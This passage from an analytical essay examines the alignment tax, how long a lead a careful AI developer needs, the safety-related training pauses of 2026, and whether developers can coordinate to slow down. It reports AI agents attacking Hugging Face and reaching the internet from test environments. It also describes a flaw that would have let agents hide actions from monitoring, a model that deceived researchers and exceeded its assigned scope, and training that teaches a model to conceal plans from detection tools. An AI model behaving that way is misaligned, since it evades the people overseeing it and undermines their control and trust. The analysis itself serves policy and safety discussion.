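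He thought finding a fault would be much quicker than fixing it. A company that removes only the symptoms will eventually stop getting alarms, but its AI will still be unsafe. He also expected solutions that worked in small experiments to take far longer to fit into a large system, just as adding a feature to Twitter is harder than adding one to a simple copy written in an afternoon.

When he published the list, Soares warned that it was narrow and that the main difficulty would come earlier. Developers might have tools that occasionally show the system planning to kill everyone, but not know how to change its goals. If they trained it until the tools stopped showing such plans, it might learn to plan in ways the tools couldn't detect. In that case, extra time would help only if researchers used it to discover something new. The low-tax thesis would then fail because no working alignment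 method existed, rather than because a developer's lead was too short.

### A lead of more than a year

According to a note published with the list, Soares and Yudkowsky expect a careful group to lose to a less careful one by default, with disastrous results. To avoid this, the careful group needs enough resources to reach AGI more than a year ahead of its rivals. It also needs to keep its methods secret, or it will lose its lead as soon as it has one. A lead long enough for a project to do its safety work without being overtaken is called a safe lead.

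By Yudkowsky's figures, a one-year lead would be just enough for a project that would take two years if done carelessly. But a rival that steals a finished model immediately gains all the work that went into it. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky worried about companies in which 150 people know the important ideas and every system administrator can copy the code. He wanted AI companies to let small groups keep their findings secret, even from colleagues.

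Secrecy conflicts with publishing safety methods so that competitors can adopt them. Anthropic's strategy includes publishing such methods, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Publishing a method that affects only safety gives up little of the company's lead, but a safety method can also make models more useful, as RLHF did. A company that keeps such a method secret protects its lead and leaves its rivals' systems less safe.

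Getting ahead can be harmful too. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the whole field. If a careful company gains three months on its rivals by racing, and they respond by working faster, everyone may have less time for safety.

Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in those practices when recruits told them this was why they had joined. If caution attracts good researchers, a careful project may have more talent than its rivals, which could offset some of the delay. Yudkowsky's proposition leaves this possibility out by assuming that the projects have similar ideas and computing power. Amodei doesn't estimate how large the effect of caution on recruitment is.

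### Doing the work in advance

The delay also depends on when the safety work happens. Suppose a project needs nine months of safety work. If researchers finish five months of it before the project starts and do two more during pretraining, only the remaining two months delay the release, even though the total effort is the same.

Leike suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the whole alignment field's work could be counted as part of the development tax on AGI. If the field found a method that worked for systems of any ability, that work would only have to be done once, and later projects would only have to apply the method.

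A developer that already has a method still needs time to fit it to a particular system and test the result. The developer can make many of the discoveries on Soares's list only after the system exists. Advance research should therefore shorten the search for a method more than it shortens the final testing.

Developers can also reuse alignment work from one model on the next. The steps of RLHF mostly happen in sequence, and each needs its own debugging. They took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

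Leike warns that these techniques will stop working once people struggle to judge a model's work, and the tools for AI-assisted judging were still under development when he wrote. The nine-month delay could then recur. If a method delays the first model by nine months and the next two by three months each, the average delay is five months. But the delay is longest when developers need a new method because the old ones can't make a system safe.

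### Why both figures could be right

Leike's three months and Yudkowsky's 50% measure different things. Leike counts the time from the end of pretraining until the model is aligned enough to release. Yudkowsky compares the total time a careful project takes with the total time a careless one takes.

Suppose research and pretraining take every developer 12 months. A careless developer then spends two months making its model useful, finishing in 14 months. A careful developer spends three months on RLHF, finishing in 15. The time tax is three months by Leike's measure, but the careful developer takes only one month, or 7%, longer than its rival.

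Now suppose the same companies are building a system powerful enough to be dangerous. The careful developer still spends three months on RLHF, but needs six more to test the system and rebuild the parts that fail. Its project takes 21 months, 50% longer than the careless developer's 14. Yudkowsky's proposition is true in this case, even though the RLHF pipeline is as fast as before.

The two also have different standards for success. Leike was writing about assistants that are good enough to sell and that a company can keep improving after release, while Yudkowsky was writing about a system whose developers might not get a second chance. OpenAI's progress from nine months to three is good evidence that developers get faster at repeating a method, but not of how long they'd need to make a much more powerful system safe. Yudkowsky's comparisons with rockets don't show that aligned chat assistants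 are released late.

### How far ahead are the leading companies?

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a careful project needs a nine-month lead if an ordinary project would take 18 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a recent essay in which Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the same rule, a three-month lead is enough only if the ordinary project would take no more than six months, and a lead of 6 to 12 months is enough if it would take one to two years.

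Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models of any kind. It also estimates that a model stays at the top of Epoch's capability index for a median of about seven weeks. Neither figure measures one company's lead over another. For example, a model can lose the top place to the same company's next model while that company remains months ahead of everyone else.

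The lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival that cuts corners. If all the American companies were equally careful, their lead over Chinese developers might just cover a nine-month delay. If one of them were less careful, the others would have a lead of only a few months over it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that even the longer lead is far too short. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants development to pause as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. Nobody can check this judgement against a schedule, because the problems are unsolved, but if it is right, Yudkowsky's nine months would be much too low.

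A lead of a given number of months also becomes a larger advantage in capability as development speeds up. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At double the pace, a three-month lead is as large an advantage in capability as a six-month lead was before.

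Safety work will delay a project proportionally more if AI speeds it up less than the rest of the project. Suppose AI cuts an 18-month project to nine months, and a careful version needs what used to be nine additional months of safety work. If AI also halves the safety work, the careful project still takes 50% longer than the careless one. If the safety work still takes nine months, because it requires long tests and human judgement, the careful project takes twice as long. Chen and colleagues expected something similar for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

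### The delays of 2026

AI companies delayed training and releases for safety reasons several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how much time they are willing to lose.

| Company | What it delayed | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
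| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, weakened that pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

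The change makes a safe lead a condition for pausing. There is a reason for this, since a company that pauses while others continue may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But the condition also removes the commitment to pause when the race is closest, which is when a company has the strongest reason to neglect safety. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, each can say its lead is too small.

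OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the company announced new procedures to keep control of its models during training.

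Anthropic then halted some of its own reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its agents had also taken unauthorized action on the internet from testing environments.

OpenAI had another incident in September, despite its August repairs. One of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

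During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. People would probably have taken longer to do this search without the agents, which is some evidence that AI can speed up safety work as well as capability work.

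The search didn't find every weakness in OpenAI's defenses that year. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

All this resembles Soares's warning about removing symptoms one at a time, but imperfectly, because OpenAI was mostly repairing the barriers around its models. A company can fix a barrier in days without retraining anything, while making a model that doesn't try to get past the barriers may take much longer. Even so, OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

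### A model OpenAI decided not to release

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what Soares had in mind, because the fault was in the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

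OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Customers waiting for 6.1 could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and they got a successor two and a half to seven weeks after 6.1 was due, depending on which day of the month OpenAI had planned to release it.

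OpenAI found an alignment fault in a nearly finished flagship model, gave up the release, and apparently remained competitive. This counts against the idea that every such discovery delays a project by many months. But the reports don't show how OpenAI corrected the fault, or how thoroughly. GPT-6.2 might have better goals, or it might only have stopped the misbehavior that the tests could detect.

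### What Anthropic's six weeks cost

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, which a thief would need to copy it, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. If its lead over the nearest American rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it, though the added security is meant to protect the rest from theft.

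Postponing pretraining by six weeks may delay the whole project by much less. Lifland's group estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start with better methods. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule while AI came to automate AI research, full automation would arrive about two weeks later.

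His estimates are uncertain because they depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development. They still show why nobody can add up the delays in the table and compare the total with Yudkowsky's nine months. Yudkowsky is measuring the time to finish the whole project, and a company can postpone one stage while the others go ahead.

Outsiders also cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for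 the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise can't be credited to the delay because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

The longer delays are better evidence of how much time a company can lose and still compete. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In October 2026 he wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic survived both delays and completed the largest initial public offering on record that November. In a commercial market, a company can lose several months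 and catch up with its next model. Soares and Yudkowsky were concerned with a race in which the first superintelligence ends the competition, so a project that arrived six months late could not catch up.

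## Cheap alignment or agreement between developers

A careful project that needs more time than its rivals can still succeed if the rivals agree to wait. Under Christiano's distinction between reducing the alignment tax and paying it, such an agreement is a way of paying it. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum traces the distinction to his talk *Current work in AI alignment*. In their introduction to the term, markovial and Dakara describe paying the tax as accepting extra costs to avoid deploying a system until it is aligned.

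A company could pay the tax alone, but an agreement keeps members from losing customers to other members that refuse to pay. *AI alignment landscape* includes a summary of Christiano's map of the field, which treats improving developers' ability to pay the tax as a branch of policy work.

### Why Christiano didn't want to rely on agreement

Christiano's main worry in November 2016 was that a few defectors could overtake everyone who kept an agreement to handicap powerful AI. He thought humanity would eventually have to become reliable at handling technologies with this problem, but wasn't reliable yet. He also thought there were few ways to ruin the future permanently, so he was unwilling to accept a significant risk of one, even if people would probably handle these technologies well.

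An agreement would also have to last for an unknown time. If prosaic AI arrived before any alignment method was ready, people would have to restrain themselves until researchers finished one. An agreement with a 5% chance of breaking down each year would have about a 90% chance of lasting two years and a 60% chance of lasting ten. Alignment research done in advance makes agreement less risky by shortening the wait.

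Christiano conceded that this argument depends on alignment being possible. If nobody could align prosaic AI, developers couldn't catch up on alignment after building it, and preventing a catastrophe would require coordination. He didn't think anyone had strong evidence that alignment is impossible. Showing that a problem can't be solved requires ruling out every possible solution, which is as hard as showing that nobody can break into a computer system. But he thought AI researchers probably wouldn't seriously discuss the coordination they'd need without such evidence.

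### Would proof of danger persuade anyone?

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, examined this idea in a 2017 post about the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI. She described his strategy as trying to turn any AI technology into an equally powerful aligned one until someone finds a fundamental obstruction. Finding one would help convince others that they had to coordinate, because aligned AI couldn't win by competing.

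Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long debated these questions with Christiano, expected that efficient aligned systems were possible in principle but would take much more time and money to build. He thought there were many messy reasons for this, which wouldn't amount to a proof. Even if researchers showed that one design couldn't be aligned, he wrote, the people who needed convincing would assume that some other design could be both aligned and competitive.

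Christiano replied that developers would only need to agree that one line of research was dangerous. They could then switch to another, or continue and accept that they needed other precautions. Dai then objected that researchers might know how to align systems built with technique A and systems built with technique B, but not the more efficient systems that use both. Christiano hoped to solve A, then B, then the combination, starting with whatever techniques developers seemed likely to use. He admitted that this plan had little chance of working without new concepts.

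Taylor thought a long series of failures could persuade people almost as well as a proof. She expected that, if Dai was right, within ten years researchers would have tried to align many algorithms and found that each aligned version lacked some source of power. They would have added the missing source, found another one missing, and had good reason to think this would never end. Those ten years run out in 2027. The experiments on current models don't show this pattern, since better training methods removed much of the measured loss. However, those experiments mostly concern behavior that people can judge.

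David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who expected large trade-offs between safety and performance, wanted to work directly on coordination before AI became very powerful. Christiano agreed that this was a good project and wanted more people to take it up. He said he worked on alignment himself because it might succeed even if coordination failed, and because convincing evidence that alignment was hard would help bring coordination about. He acknowledged that the second reason would be much weaker if someone could already get AI researchers to restrict access to AI should it prove dangerous, and he thought a sufficiently persuasive and accomplished person probably could.

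### When a lower tax helps an agreement

The size of the tax also affects how much a developer gains by breaking an agreement to align. In the earlier example, each unaligned product causes harm of 50, which the ten developers share equally. A developer that breaks the agreement saves the tax but bears 5 of the harm it causes, so it gains the tax minus 5.

| Tax | Payoff if all ten align | Gain from breaking the agreement | Payoff without an agreement | Benefit of the agreement to each |
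|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| 8 | 92 | 3 | 50 | 42 |
| 4 | 96 | −1 | 96 | 0 |

As the tax falls from 40 to 8, an agreement becomes more valuable and the temptation to break it almost disappears. Over this range, research that reduces the tax and diplomacy that gets developers to align complement each other. Once the tax is below 5, every developer aligns anyway, so an agreement adds nothing.

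A larger temptation also requires stricter enforcement. If outsiders catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 30 to deter a developer at a tax of 20, but only 6 at a tax of 8. Bad publicity might be a large enough penalty at the lower tax. Better inspection also helps, since catching nine violations in ten would reduce the penalty needed at a tax of 20 from 30 to about 17.

Confidence that alignment will be cheap can nevertheless prevent a useful agreement. Suppose the developers must decide now whether to build a way to check one another, at a cost of 10 each, and don't yet know whether the tax will be 4 or 20. The agreement will be worth nothing if the tax is 4, and 30 to each developer if it is 20. If they think a tax of 4 is 80% likely, the expected benefit is 6 each, so they don't build it. If they think it is 50% likely, the expected benefit is 15 each, so they do. If the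 tax turns out to be 20, the confident developers end up with 50 each, while the less confident ones end up with 70 each after paying for inspection.

Lowering the alignment tax helps, but being too confident that it will be low is dangerous. Christiano avoids this mistake because he treated alignment research as a way to find out whether coordination was necessary. A company that sells AI has a reason to be less careful, since an agreement between developers would limit its business.

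### Paying a fee to reduce the tax

Developers could also pay into a fund that makes alignment cheaper. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models a go-between that helps competing companies share data, computing power and some discoveries. It charges them a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research. Because sharing speeds up AI development, the fee is meant to equal the extra harm that the speedup can be expected to cause. (A Pigouvian tax is one that makes people pay for harm they impose on others.)

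The model builds on earlier work about the "suicide region", the conditions under which companies race even though they expect to lose by it. Let I be the cost of entering the race, D the damage from a disaster, S the share of the value that goes to the company that finishes second, and π the probability that the finished AI is safe. The region exists whenever

(1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S).

With I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0.25, the right-hand side is 5, so the region disappears once the probability of safety reaches 95%. Kapelko assumes that π = 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>, where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. After two years, a λ of 0.5 gives a 63% probability of safety, and a λ of 1.5 gives 95%. Tripling the rate of safety research would therefore eliminate the suicide region in this example, and the fees pay for the increase.

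The result depends on the runner-up getting something. If S is 0.01, the region remains until safety reaches about 99.9%. If the winner takes everything, the region remains as long as there is any risk, so the fund can't eliminate it by speeding up research. Companies also have the strongest reason to race when the winner takes everything.

Companies must also be willing to pay the fee, so it can cover the harm only when the harm is small compared with what they save by using the go-between. Suppose two companies would gain 100 from sharing, and arranging the deal themselves would cost 40. They will pay the go-between at most 40. If the speedup adds 60 to the expected harm, a fee that covers the harm is too high, and they will do better arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko argues that the go-between can exclude companies that bypass it from later deals, but exclusion doesn't deter companies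 that would do better without the go-between every time.

The money must also go to research that doesn't speed up AI. Kapelko assumes that a share ρ of the fund ends up advancing capabilities and proves that, when ρ is too high, giving the go-between more business doesn't help. The paper uses Ren and colleagues' correlation between safety benchmarks and general capability as the value of ρ. This is convenient but questionable, because a correlation between test scores doesn't measure the fraction of a budget that makes AI more powerful. The concern itself is real, since RLHF research was meant to make models follow human wishes and also made them much more useful.

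### The letter of July 2026

Interest in agreement grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

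Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces most of the letter. The signatories' main concern is that AI systems that automate AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control them. They say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier together. This is Christiano's defection argument, made by employees of the companies that would have to keep an agreement.

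OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In the statement thezvi quotes, it said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools for doing so. Neither the letter nor the endorsement commits OpenAI to slowing down at any particular point.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither defected. In the ten-developer example, the developers face this dilemma at any tax between 5 and 50. Axios also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the world might have to pace AI development to give society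 time to prepare.

If the attack did change minds, Dai was right that a proof about one design wouldn't be what persuaded people, and Christiano was right that they would want strong evidence of danger before discussing coordination. The timing is consistent with that, since OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack a week before the letter appeared. But the letter is about automated research and would have made sense without the attack.

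### What the measures bind anyone to

A proposal from 2023 gives a way to judge the promises that followed. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and so do the others until they have adequate precautions. The proposal has four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
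- Developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions.
- They all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires both the tests and the pause.

*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey didn't test whether a company would pause while its rivals carried on.

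Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Outside inspection is useful for a later agreement because it raises the chance of catching a violation, but neither pledge commits a company to slow down if the evaluators find a problem.

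On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord covers more of the industry than the evaluator pledges do, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Laws can impose the same alignment tax on rival developers even if they don't trust one another. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and an Illinois law requires audits.

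| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government | Nothing |
| Evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Admit outside evaluators | Public criticism |
| White House accord | Six companies | Set up controls, an auditor and a board committee | Public or political criticism |
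| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU | Test models, reduce risks and report incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Financial penalties |
| Illinois's law | Large developers | Undergo audits | Legal penalties |

None of these measures goes beyond the weakest version of the scheme described in *Coordinated Pausing*. The laws make testing, disclosure and precautions mandatory, but none requires all developers to stop when one developer's model fails a test. They mainly prevent a company from gaining an advantage over its rivals by skipping required safety work.

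Even that depends on which companies the laws cover. Many of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act begin at $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, Amodei says this spares smaller companies that are unlikely to build frontier models, but start-ups dispute that the threshold frees them from extra work. The burden can also differ greatly among the companies covered. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. SB 53 would require a well-funded developer with a powerful model but little revenue to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about its models, but not to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

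The lawmakers behind the three state laws didn't think legislation was enough. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the leading companies to work together and wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. A state can set rules for companies that do business there, but it can't make a developer in China slow down. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to delay products, so American companies can't assume that a private one would be legal. That gives them a reason to want a government involved, apart from enforcement.

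The slowdowns of October and November were still decisions by individual companies. OpenAI ended its September pause when it judged its own repairs sufficient, and Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run didn't oblige its rivals to wait. Even with access from OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified its fixes when they reported in October. An agreement to slow down would need inspectors who could verify such fixes at every participating company, and a decision in advance about what happens when they find a violation.
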